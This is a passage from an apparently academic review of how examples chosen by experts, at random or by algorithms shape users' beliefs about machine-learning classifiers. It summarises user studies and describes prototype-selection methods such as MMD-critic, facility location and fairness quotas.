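An older experiment suggests that typical examples can improve people's opinion of a system that has just failed. Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people sketch an object and a program tries to recognise it. Some users saw typical drawings of the object they had tried to draw. Others saw comparative examples, drawings of other objects that resembled their sketch. When the program failed to recognise a sketch, users who saw typical drawings felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always have this effect, possibly because they sometimes exposed the program's limitations.

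People who see several neat drawings of a bicycle may blame their own sketch when a model fails to recognise it. Similarly, a doctor who sees four dark, irregular "typical melanomas" after a classifier misses a pale one could decide that the patient's lesion was unusual, when the classifier may be bad at recognising a common kind of melanoma. The textbook cases that experts choose are much like the neat drawings. Similar cases with other diagnoses would reveal more of the classifier's weaknesses and make it look worse.

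### When every example is a success

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which healthy volunteers played people with diabetes. A fictional program advised them on their insulin dose. With each piece of advice, one group saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. The examples never included a mistake, although in the second experiment the program was wrong a third of the time. A second group saw if-then rules instead of examples, and a third saw no explanation.

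Participants who saw examples followed the program's advice significantly more often than those who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. A careful reader would have learned nothing from these examples about how often the program was wrong, so the increase in compliance looks like selection neglect.

Two other results make that reading less certain. The if-then rules also increased compliance, and the difference between rules and examples was not significant, so people may simply be more willing to follow advice that comes with any explanation. Participants also overestimated the program's accuracy (74.8% on average, against a true 66.7%) whether or not they had seen examples. The feedback they received on their decisions during a practice period may have influenced these estimates more than the examples did. With only about 15 people in each group,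 the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the examples on the estimates.

In the first experiment, participants who saw examples were no better than those without explanations at identifying the factor that had decided the program's advice. How well people thought they understood the program had no relation to how well they could predict its advice (a correlation of −0.007). Users' reports that an example helped them understand a model are therefore weak evidence that it did.

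### First impressions

The order in which examples appear affects people, though the selection formula ignores it. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, examined how users of an explainable system are affected by seeing its strengths or its weaknesses first. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) reports that people who saw strengths early came to rely on the system too readily and made more errors, while those who saw weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated the system.

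Experts often choose the examples for training sessions or the first screen of a new tool. If they choose clear and successful cases, as a teacher would, those examples may influence how people use the tool long afterward. Opening with failures also has a risk. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes an exercise meant to help users judge an AI system's performance by looking for its faults. The paper warns that showing people a system's weaknesses can anchor their expectations too low, so that they rely on it less than they should.

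A set of only errors would be as biased as a set of only successes. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a set of five examples with one error would match its accuracy. Even then, where the error appears in the sequence might affect what people conclude about the classifier.

The effect may also differ between people. In *User Profiling in Human-AI Design*, Nourani, Hashky and Ragan (2024) gave participants a positive or negative first impression of an AI system and grouped them by their existing beliefs about technology. They concluded that designers could use such user profiles to help reduce bias, instead of using one solution for everyone. An expert who picks one set of examples for all users cannot adapt to these differences.

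### Oncologists who distrusted the examples

Examples can also lower people's trust, for reasons that have little to do with selection neglect. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) asked ten oncologists to think aloud while looking at a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return. The system gave one patient a 61% risk. The researchers then revealed an explanation consisting of a few earlier patients whose data had influenced the prediction.

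Seven of the ten oncologists said the examples confused or misled them, and only three understood how the explanation was supposed to work. One wondered whether the system had compared the patient with only the two people on screen or with a larger group. The display stated that the prediction was based on more than 1,000 patients, but this was easy to miss beside two detailed case histories. In a complex case, an oncologist rejected the comparison because the example patient had received different treatment and surgery.

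Some of these doctors seemed to think the examples were the whole collection rather than a random sample from it, so they sensibly doubted a prediction that appeared to rest on two patients. Medical training may have encouraged this doubt, because doctors learn to distrust small samples. Their belief about how the model works was false, but it makes people rely on the model less.

An algorithm picked the example patients, so the study cannot show whether an expert would have chosen clearer ones. An expert might have avoided the patient whose treatment didn't match, which could have made the explanation easier to accept without improving the prediction. The study was also small and had no comparison group, and the doctors saw only two mock-up screens. One doctor found the display clearer and simpler once the examples appeared.

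### What newer studies add

The closest recent study to a test of curated examples is Müller's (2025) railway safety study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*. Müller showed 33 participants photographs of people near railway tracks, which an AI system had supposedly labelled dangerous or not dangerous. To explain each label, the screen displayed five image snippets with the message that this was what the AI had seen. There was no AI, and Müller had assembled every set of snippets by hand. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

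Müller used five kinds of example sets. The table describes them for a photograph of a person walking on the tracks and gives the average ratings across all the scenes.

| Kind of set | What the five snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
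| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

When participants agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous, they gave it 90.8 points on average if the examples were precise and 44.3 if they were irrelevant. It was reasonable to rate the AI lower for irrelevant examples, because the instructions presented the examples as evidence of what it had detected, and a system that labels a scene dangerous because someone is wearing blue jeans is right by luck. But if an expert had replaced those examples with precise ones in a post-hoc display, the ratings would probably have risen even though the system was still responding to the jeans.

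Müller had expected people to appreciate variety. A set that shows different activities on the tracks suggests that the AI has recognised that being on the tracks is what makes the scene dangerous. But participants rated these sets below the precise ones, and about the same as sets that consistently showed the wrong action. An expert who wants users to approve of a model might therefore do best with five nearly identical examples, even though a varied set would show more of the range of cases the model treats alike. This incentive is worrying if developers judge explanations by users' ratings.

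Even with precise examples, participants gave the AI's verdict that a scene was safe only 33.1 points when they disagreed with it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, explanations often made wrong predictions convincing. This is probably because most people can judge whether a person standing on a railway track is in danger, but cannot identify a bird's exact species. Examples may therefore have the most influence on users who are least able to check the model's answers.

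Some people find examples convenient. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 11 participants described example-based explanations as easy, understandable and a quick way to compare applications. Twelve made favourable comments about if-then rules and six about counterfactuals, which show how an application would have to change to get a different result. These participants may have had less trouble than the oncologists because loan applicants have a few listed attributes that anyone can compare. Their comments do not show whether the examples gave them accurate beliefs about the model.

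### Evidence that examples help

The most favourable evidence comes from medicine. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, including 11 that used example-based methods. They associate example-based and concept-based methods with improvements in both clinicians' performance and their opinions of the system. In one of the example-based studies, diagnostic accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. For heatmaps and similar methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, they found clearer evidence that clinicians' opinions improved than that their decisions did.

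Such improvements would be surprising if examples generally misled people. Users can compare relevant past cases with the current one, and this benefit may outweigh the harm from some selection bias. But the improvement of 2.1 percentage points is modest, and it came from a study that also tried to stop clinicians from accepting the AI's answers too easily, so it may not carry over to a display that only adds four typical cases.

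Example-based explanations also include more than the examples that experts choose. About half of the example-based methods in Ud Din and colleagues' review are counterfactuals, which in medical imaging are usually altered versions of the patient's own scan. Experts don't pick these from an archive, so their success is little evidence about curated sets. In the largest study of counterfactuals, with 118 participants, people understood and trusted them more than two kinds of heatmap, but the participants were not medical experts.

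Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because so few clinicians took part. Two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer. Only six studies directly measured whether explanations encouraged clinicians to accept wrong answers. Only two of those found that explanations helped, and both had added special safeguards. One study of ProtoPNet found that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, much as Kim and colleagues had found with birds.

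Clinicians' reports of their own understanding may also be unreliable. In one of the stronger studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output. How well they understood the output varied considerably between kinds, and often differed from how well they thought they understood it. This agrees with the results of van der Waa and colleagues, and means the review's many favourable ratings for understanding deserve less weight than its measurements of accuracy.

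Together with the economics experiments, this evidence supports the worry that good examples can help people decide about the case in front of them while giving them a false idea of how the model performs on other cases. A doctor who diagnoses one patient correctly with the help of four well-chosen examples of melanoma might wrongly believe that the classifier rarely misses one. Most of the studies in the review measured the effect of examples on decisions, and few asked clinicians to estimate how often the model would fail.

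### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared examples chosen by experts with random ones from the same reference pool and measured what people then believed about the model. The claim that experts' choices distort those beliefs is therefore inferred from two separate bodies of work, one showing that experts select cases in consistent directions and the other that people often fail to correct for selection.

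The existing user studies vary something other than how experts choose examples. Müller varied how well the examples matched the scene, but included no set chosen by a railway expert or at random. Jongejan and Holbrook compared two kinds of example, both selected by a program. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, compared ways for a system to retrieve and present past cases, and measured how good and how convincing people found the explanations.

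A direct test would be straightforward. Researchers could take one classifier and one archive, ask several dermatologists to pick four exemplars each, and draw an equal number of random sets. Using several sets of each kind would help separate bias from chance. Each participant would see one set, then estimate how often the classifier is right, overall and for particular groups such as patients with dark skin. They would also predict its answers on new cases. Comparing their responses with the classifier's actual performance would reveal errors that asking about trust would miss.

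A third group could see the experts' sets with an accurate description of how the experts chose them. If this group's beliefs were more accurate than those of people who saw the same sets without the description, selection neglect would be a likely cause of the difference. If both groups made the same mistakes, the cause might be something else, such as the belief that any system with a professional-looking explanation must be good.

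The experiment would need more people than most studies of this kind have had. In the second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, participants' estimates of the program's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. With that much variation and 15 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 9 points or more. In the example at the start of this section, complete selection neglect raises the estimate by 14 points, from 80% to 94%. If only half the participants neglected selection, as Enke's results suggest could happen, the average would rise by 7 points, which a study of that size could easily miss. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 50 people in each group.

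## Is expert choice worse than automatic or random choice?

An experiment that compares experts' examples with random ones uses random choice as the standard, and a teacher could reasonably object to that. Teachers seldom pick examples at random, and an unrepresentative set sometimes teaches better than a representative one. If a dermatologist picks four unusually clear examples of melanoma, they may be useful because they are clearer than average.

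### Clear examples can teach better

Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, taught people to sort mammograms into normal and tumorous. One group trained on a representative range of images, and a second group trained only on images that an earlier study had found relatively unambiguous, a method called idealised training. The second group was more accurate on a test with a range of images, but had difficulty with test images that were very unlike those it had trained on.

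Hornsby and Love attribute the benefit to the limits of memory. People often classify a new case by recalling a few similar ones, and which ones they recall is partly random. Someone who has studied ambiguous cases will sometimes recall one from the wrong category.

Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used a mathematical version of this idea to work out which examples would teach best. Their learner sorts lines into a shorter and a longer category. Faced with a new line, it adds up the line's similarity to the remembered members of each category, which gives two totals, A and B. It then chooses the first category with probability

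A^γ / (A^γ + B^γ)

where γ (gamma) reflects how much of its memory the learner can use. A γ of about 4.8 fitted people's behaviour in an earlier experiment. If A is 10% larger than B, a learner with that value chooses the first category 61% of the time. With a γ ten times as large, it would do so 99% of the time. A learner with plenty of capacity can therefore learn from many different sets, but a limited one needs examples that keep the totals far apart. The best set for the limited learner had two tight clusters of lines, one clearly short and one clearly long.

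Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people on 20 lines each and tested them on 60. People who saw the two distant clusters or lines spread evenly outward from the boundary did better than people who saw random lines. But people who saw only lines close to the boundary did worse than the random group. Whether an unrepresentative set helps therefore depends on which cases it leaves out.

The chosen sets' advantage over random lines may have come partly from cleaner feedback. Line length predicted the category only imperfectly, so a random set could include a fairly long line labelled as belonging to the shorter category. The chosen sets had no such exceptions.

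The best set was also symmetrical, with both clusters equally far from the boundary. In the earlier example of a model with two prototypes, exaggerating the melanoma moved the boundary, and exaggerating the mole by the same amount moved it back. People may react similarly, in which case a dermatologist who shows striking melanomas beside ordinary moles, or shows no moles at all, would lose some of the benefit of idealised training. This is an inference, because nobody in these studies learned from one-sided sets.

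Easy examples are not always best for teaching. In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained people on photographs of skin lesions and found no direct evidence that starting with easy ones was better or worse than starting with hard ones. They also cite experiments with complex visual categories in which starting with hard cases worked better, possibly because hard cases make learners abandon simple rules early.

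All of these studies measured how well people learned a category, not what they believed about an AI model. A patient could learn what melanoma looks like from four clear examples and still not know that the classifier misses pale melanomas. The teacher's objection is therefore sound when the examples are meant to teach the disease, but it doesn't show which examples best explain the model.

### Choosing examples for a target belief

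Bayesian Teaching makes the purpose of the examples explicit. The teacher, usually a program, starts with a belief that the user should reach and a mathematical model of how the user learns. It then favours the examples most likely to lead that modelled learner to the belief. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general formula:

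P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′)

Here Θ is the target belief and x is a candidate set of examples. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that the modelled learner would hold the target belief after seeing x. P(x) is any prior preference among sets, such as a preference for small ones. The sum covers all candidate sets, so the probabilities add up to 1. The result, P_T(x | Θ), is the probability that the teacher shows x.

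Suppose a hospital's classifier relies on ink marks, and a teacher with no prior preference must choose between two sets of examples. Set A has four textbook melanomas without ink. Set B has two melanomas and two harmless moles, all with ink marks and all labelled melanoma by the classifier. If the target belief is "melanomas are dark and irregular", the learner might reach it with probability 0.8 after set A and 0.2 after set B, so the teacher would show set A 80% of the time. If the target belief is "this classifier responds to ink", the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.45, so the teacher would show set B 90% of the time (0.45 divided by the sum, 0.5).

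When Bayesian Teaching is used for explanations, the examples are always meant to teach something about the AI model, such as its answer in a particular case. A domain expert who picks "typical melanomas" is usually thinking about the disease. Even an excellent teacher of that subject may therefore choose different examples from the ones the user needs to understand the model.

### What happened when people saw the chosen examples

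*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on 631 people recruited online. Each participant saw 150 pictures, one at a time, and guessed which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The researchers chose the pictures so that the classifier was wrong about 100 of them. Some participants also saw four example pictures, two for each label. Some saw highlights on the parts of each picture that most affected the classifier's choice of label, and some saw both.

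Participants who had no explanation mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would. They predicted its answer 85% of the time when it was right, but only 33% of the time when it was wrong. The more familiar the two categories were, the better people predicted its correct answers and the worse they predicted its mistakes.

With both helpful examples and highlights, participants predicted 44% of the classifier's mistakes, but accuracy on its correct answers dropped slightly, to 79%. Overall they were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the group without explanations. Random guessing would also have scored 50%, so even with the full explanation, people predicted the classifier's behavior poorly.

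The highlights accounted for the improvement in people's predictions when the classifier was wrong. In one case, the classifier had labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole", and the highlights showed that the weathervane had influenced it more than the building had. Helpful examples, which were chosen to convey the model's behaviour, improved people's predictions when the classifier was right, especially for unfamiliar categories, but made no reliable difference when it was wrong.

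This may be because Yang, Vong and colleagues modeled the human participant with essentially the same neural network that they were explaining. Examples that lead this network to mistake a barn for a flagpole may not lead a person to expect that mistake.

The study also gives weaker evidence about random choice than it seems to. Helpful examples did better than the "random" condition, but the researchers filled that condition with sets spread evenly from very unhelpful to very helpful, as scored by the modelled learner. In about two-fifths of the trials, the set clearly favoured the label that the classifier had not given. Sets drawn at random from the archive might have done better.

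### Algorithms that pick outliers

Automatic selection can also favour unusual examples. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) found that STRICT, an existing teaching algorithm, tended to pick outliers. STRICT models a learner who sorts images by some rule and may switch to another when an image contradicts it. At each step, the algorithm adds the image that would most reduce the learner's expected errors.

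This may be because of how the algorithm treats wrong rules. When a rule gives an image the wrong label, the algorithm multiplies the probability that the learner will adopt that rule by 1/(1 + e^(αm)), where m is how confidently the rule gave the wrong label and α, which the researchers set at 0.5, reflects how consistently the learner follows a rule. This leaves 38% of the probability if m is 1, but only about 2% if m is 8. The rules in this model are most confident about images far from their boundaries, so one very unusual image can eliminate more wrong rules than several ordinary ones. A person who sees that image may learn much less from it than the algorithm predicts.

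Mac Aodha and colleagues built a new version, EXPLAIN, that favours images close to the rest of their class, in other words those with high central tendency. It also highlights the parts of each image that identify the class, and prefers images whose highlights are easy to interpret. They tested it with about 40 online participants for each combination of method and image collection. Participants studied 20 images and then classified 20 new ones, with these average accuracies:

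| Images | Random | Random with highlights | STRICT | EXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Eye scans | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

STRICT tended to select outliers, but this did less harm than one might expect. It matched random choice on butterflies and beat it on the other two collections. Surprisingly, random images with highlights beat EXPLAIN by more than 12 points, as the last row shows.

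The fourth character in EXPLAIN's sequence looked very different from the third, though both belonged to the same class, and most participants misclassified it. Everyone taught by EXPLAIN saw this sequence, but each person in the random groups saw a different one, so an unlucky random choice affected only one learner. A set of examples chosen by an expert has the same weakness as EXPLAIN's sequence, because every user sees any mistake the expert makes.

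The researchers then replaced the network's measure of similarity with one based on how 51 people grouped the characters, and rated the highlights by hand. EXPLAIN's accuracy rose to 65.4%, the best result for that collection. The quality of an automatic choice therefore depends heavily on whether the algorithm's measure of similarity matches people's judgments.

Automatic choice also depends on decisions people make beforehand. Mac Aodha and colleagues first removed the training images that their best available rule could not classify correctly. This makes sense when teaching beginners, but in an explanation of a classifier, the same filter could remove the cases that show where the classifier fails.

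### Examples that flatter the model

Some systems explain their predictions while they are still being trained. The model selects a case and shows its prediction with an explanation, and a person supplies the correct label. The model usually selects cases where it is uncertain. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, pointed out that a model makes some mistakes with high confidence and will not select those cases. A person who sees it improve on the selected cases may conclude that it works well everywhere, a problem they called narrative bias.

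In a demonstration with artificial data, 100 red points formed 25 small clusters among 941 blue points. A model that began with about ten labelled points found a few of the red clusters and kept selecting points near their edges for labelling. It classified the other red clusters as blue with high confidence, and nothing on the screen would have suggested that they existed.

The team ran a larger test in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020). They measured narrative bias as the model's F1 score on the queried cases minus its F1 score on separate test cases. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the artificial data, the usual method of querying uncertain cases overstated the model's F1 score by 0.34.

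In 12 of the 15 original, real data sets, the cases the model selected made it look worse than it was, presumably because it selected uncertain cases, which are hard. The selected cases made the model look better than it was in all 15 only after the researchers added groups of serious, confident mistakes to the data. Users who see cases a model selected therefore can't tell whether those cases make it look better or worse than it is unless they know whether it makes many confident mistakes.

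### Letting a person look for the mistakes

The proposed remedy is to let a person choose the examples using a summary of the whole model. In the larger test, the summary was a list of about 5 to 30 simple rules that approximated the model's behaviour. One rule, from a model of hepatitis, predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose alkaline phosphate reading was above 73. A doctor who doubts such a rule can look for a patient whose outcome contradicts it and add that patient's record to the training data.

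On the artificial data, this method had an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for the three alternatives in the main comparison. The other results were mixed. It had the best or joint best score on 15 of 30 real data sets, counting versions with and without planted mistakes. On one set of speech data it scored 0.63, while asking about uncertain cases scored 0.71.

No person took part in either study. The "supervisor" was a program with access to the correct label for every case and to information about which rules were performing worst. Making the program less attentive did little harm in the three data sets where the team tried this, but a real expert can fail in ways the program could not. For example, a dermatologist who wrongly believes that melanoma is always dark would see nothing wrong with a rule that labels every pale lesion harmless. The team also warns that people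 may misread the summary or that it may be too rough.

Displaying examples chosen this way would be very misleading. On the artificial data, the model scored about 0.69 lower on the chosen cases than on the test cases, so it was wrong about nearly all of them. Such cases are suited to correcting the model, but anyone who took them as typical would think the model useless.

Still, the method shows that the examples an expert chooses depend heavily on the task. The radiologist who rejected the scanner-mark prototypes would have chosen them first if asked to look for the model's mistakes.

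### When random choice is more accurate

If the aim is to show the average case, a standard formula combines systematic bias with chance error:

expected squared error = b² + s²/n

Here b is the expert's bias, s is the standard deviation of individual picks, and n is the number of examples. The formula assumes the picks are independent.

In the archive from the first section, diameters have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, so the mean diameter of four random picks has a typical error of 2 millimetres. Suppose a dermatologist tries to pick average melanomas, and the picks have a standard deviation of only 2 millimetres but are 1 millimetre too large on average. The mean of four of these picks has a typical error of about 1.4 millimetres, so the expert does better. The two methods are equally accurate with 12 examples, and random choice is better for any larger set. If the expert's bias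 is 3 millimetres, random choice is better with as few as two examples.

An expert can do better than this formula by deliberately balancing a large lesion with a small one. But the formula only concerns the average. Examples that cluster around the average would make melanomas look more alike than they are, whereas a random set gives some idea of how much they vary.

Another advantage of random choice is that selection neglect does no harm when the examples are a random sample. But random choice cannot correct a reference pool that leaves people out, and a small random set will usually contain nobody from a rare group.

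### Which method suits which purpose

If users need to learn what a disease looks like, an expert's clear examples are a good choice, as long as they also show the conditions people confuse with it. Harder cases should follow, because the people who trained on easy mammograms struggled with unfamiliar ones. The caption should call the pictures clear examples, not typical ones.

Random choice is better for showing how often a model is right, as long as the screen gives the correct diagnosis for each case and has room for more than a handful of cases. Four cases are too few to distinguish a classifier that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, however they are chosen. When only a few examples fit, stating the model's measured accuracy would serve users better.

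Automatic choice suits explanations of a single prediction, because an expert could not search thousands of cases for each new patient. It is reasonable if someone has checked that the algorithm's measure of similarity matches what users notice. Without that check, a random set could do better, as the results for Chinese characters suggest.

Experts are most useful for finding a model's faults, because they can recognise an implausible rule that the model applies with complete confidence. To do this, they need a summary of the model and instructions to look for errors.

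## How can a more representative set be chosen?

When a screen has room for only a few cases, random choice tends to miss rare groups, and experts tend to prefer certain kinds of case. Another approach is to define what the set of examples should achieve, then have a program search the reference pool for the set that comes closest to achieving it. This aim needs to be chosen carefully because several sensible aims lead to very different sets.

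### Three aims applied to six cases

Suppose an archive holds six melanomas that differ in a single measurement, with values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. The first four form a lower cluster and the last two form an upper one. A screen has room for two of the six cases. In the formulas below, d(i, j) is the distance between cases i and j, n is the number of cases in the archive, and S is the set of cases shown on the screen.

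If the aim is typicality, the program works out each case's average distance from the others,

A(i) = Σ d(i, j) / (n − 1)

where the sum runs over every other case j, and shows the cases with the lowest averages. The cases at 2 and 3 both average 3.8, so the screen shows two near-duplicates and hides the upper cluster.

Facility location takes its name from the problem of siting warehouses near customers. It minimises the total distance from each case to its nearest exemplar:

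F(S) = Σ min d(i, j)

Here the sum runs over all cases i, and the minimum over the exemplars j in S. When the exemplars must be real cases from the same data, the problem is also called k-medoids, where k is the number of exemplars shown. One of the best answers is 1 and 9, with one case from each cluster.

If the aim is diversity, the program maximises the distances between the exemplars themselves:

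V(S) = Σ d(j, k)

where the sum runs over every pair of exemplars in S. With two exemplars there is only one pair, so the program picks the extremes, 0 and 10.

| Aim | Cases shown | Total distance to nearest exemplar | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 2 and 3 | 16 | 7 |
| Facility location | 1 and 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Diversity | 0 and 10 | 7 | 3 |

If only one picture could be shown, typicality and facility location would agree, because the case with the lowest average distance also has the lowest total (19, for either 2 or 3). Typicality goes wrong at the second picture because it scores each case without considering the one already shown. Experts who judge candidates one at a time can make the same mistake, as the crowd workers did when they gave high ratings to several prototypes on the same part of a bird photograph.

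The diversity rule is vulnerable to bad data. If the archive also held a mislabelled image at 20, the rule would show 0 and 20. Facility location would still show one case from each cluster, and would switch to the mislabelled image only if it lay beyond 24.

The total distance also helps to decide how many pictures to show. The best single picture leaves a total of 19, the best pair leaves 5, and the best three leave 3, so a third picture adds little here.

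A related objective uses coverage, the share of cases that lie within a chosen distance of an exemplar. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a version by Bien and Tibshirani that adds up three penalties: the number of cases that no exemplar of their own class covers, the number that exemplars of other classes wrongly cover, and the number of exemplars multiplied by a chosen weight. The penalty for wrong coverage keeps the classes distinct, but it also discourages showing a melanoma that looks like many ordinary moles, which may be the case users most need to see.

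### How MMD-critic finds prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argued that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset, and that people also need to see what the prototypes leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, compares the whole dataset with the chosen prototypes using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared measure has three parts:

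MMD² = (average similarity within the data) − 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes) + (average similarity among the prototypes)

Each average includes the similarity of a case to itself, which is 1. MMD² is 0 when the prototypes have the same distribution as the data, as far as the similarity measure can detect. The middle part lowers MMD² when prototypes resemble many cases, and the last part raises it when prototypes resemble one another.

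The method usually measures similarity with a bell-shaped curve, but this example uses a straight line to make the arithmetic easier. Similarity falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 4 and stays at 0 beyond that, so cases one unit apart have a similarity of 0.75. The program then works through the six melanomas as follows.

1. It tries each case as the only prototype. The cases at 1 and 2 tie for the best result, an MMD² of 0.40, and it keeps 1.
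2. It tries adding each remaining case. Adding 2 lowers MMD² to 0.28, but adding 9 lowers it to 0.11, so it adds 9 (10 would do equally well).
3. It looks for criticisms among the cases it hasn't chosen, using the witness function.

The witness function gives each case x a score:

w(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

A positive score means the prototypes under-represent that part of the data, and a negative score means they over-represent it. The case at 3 scores 0.17 and the case at 10 scores −0.08, because the upper cluster has half of the prototypes but only a third of the cases. The program picks the case whose score is farthest from zero, so the case at 3 becomes the criticism.

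The witness function works on any set of prototypes, including one chosen by an expert. If a dermatologist had picked 2 and 3 as prototypes, 9 and 10 would have the highest scores (0.29 each), and the program would show one of them as a criticism. If it could show two criticisms, it would show 9 and 1 instead of 9 and 10, because MMD-critic adds a bonus for criticisms that differ from each other. A hospital could therefore let experts choose the prototypes and have a program choose the criticisms.

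Picking one case at a time, called greedy selection, is much faster than comparing every possible set, but it can miss the best one. Jitkrittum (2017), in lecture slides on the method, gives conditions under which greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible score. One of them limits the similarity between any two different cases to 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), where n is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases that is about a billionth, so the guarantee is of little use for the similarity measures people would want to use. The conditions may not be necessary for the guarantee, and greedy selection can work well without them.

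### The pilot study

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo also ran a small pilot study, in which four men sorted photographs of animals into groups such as red fox and kit fox. Each man answered 21 questions, three of them for practice, and worked with four kinds of display in turn:

| Display | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
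| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three displays contained the same number of images, so the chosen examples appear to have helped more than random ones. But the standard deviations ranged from 20 to 41 percentage points, and with four participants the gap between prototypes with and without criticisms could easily be due to chance. The task also tested whether people could recognise kinds of animal, and it involved no classifier. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and planned a larger one.

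### Weights and later methods

MMD-critic gives every prototype equal weight, so a viewer who sees 1 and 9 may think that the two clusters are equally common. *SPOT*, by Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, uses a form of facility location that calculates a weight for each exemplar from the cases nearest to it. The case at 1 would get a weight of 4/6 and the case at 9 would get 2/6. A screen could show these weights under the pictures so that users can see how common each cluster is.

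Their method can also choose exemplars from one collection to represent another. A hospital could select pictures from a teaching archive to match the patients in its own clinic, as long as the archive contains suitable ones. Gurumoorthy and colleagues warn against a faster method that matches each target case to its most similar candidate and selects the candidates matched most often. When one class is much larger than the others, the selected candidates come mainly from that class.

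Other researchers have tried to make prototypes differ in the reasons behind the model's predictions. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, worked with tables of patient data and similar records. They measured how much each feature, such as age or blood glucose, contributed to a prediction, and changed the k-medoids objective to

Σ min [d(i, p) + β × o(i, p)]

where p is a prototype, o(i, p) measures how far the same features matter for case i and for p, and β sets the strength of the new term. In one diabetes example, the original method found a prototype that shared only glucose with the patient as an important feature. The new method found one that also shared age and family history.

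To test a set of prototypes, the researchers gave each new case the label of its nearest prototype. The new objective improved accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset and algorithm. The gains were smaller in a larger follow-up, *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026), which measured agreement with the model's own predictions. With the same kind of feature scores as before, agreement rose in seven of the 18 combinations, fell in eight and stayed the same in three. Across all the tests, the improvement just missed statistical significance (p ≈ 0.068).

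It is also unclear why the method works. The program minimises the formula, so the new term should favour prototypes whose important features differ from the patient's. In the 2025 experiments, however, the overlap tended to rise with β. The 2025 abstract says the method improves users' comprehension, but the follow-up says this still needs testing with people.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, compared automatic prototypes with ones people had chosen. Their systems play games by comparing the current situation with a prototype of each action, such as braking. In a driving game, systems using the two kinds of prototype scored almost the same (220.9 and 220.7). People who rated how well each prototype represented its action slightly preferred the human choices for every action except accelerating.

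Prototypes taken from the centres of ordinary clusters scored about −1.6 in the same game. Cluster centres may summarise the data well, but in a prototype-based model they also have to produce good predictions.

### Quotas for groups

A set of exemplars can represent most cases well but a small group poorly. Suppose 990 patients with light skin are each 1 unit from their nearest exemplar, and ten with dark skin are each 10 units away. The average distance is 1.09 units, which looks good. *Representativity Fairness in Clustering* (2020) notes that even the variance of the distances can look reasonable when a small minority is poorly represented.

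A quota addresses this by requiring a certain number of exemplars from each group. Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern (2019), in *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization*, studied the problem

minimise the largest value of min d(i, j), with exactly k_G exemplars from each group G

which protects the case farthest from any exemplar, where facility location minimises the total. Their example was a set of 14 photographs of doctors, seven women and seven men. In each of four runs, a standard algorithm without quotas summarised them with three or four women out of four. With quotas, a user can ask for two of each.

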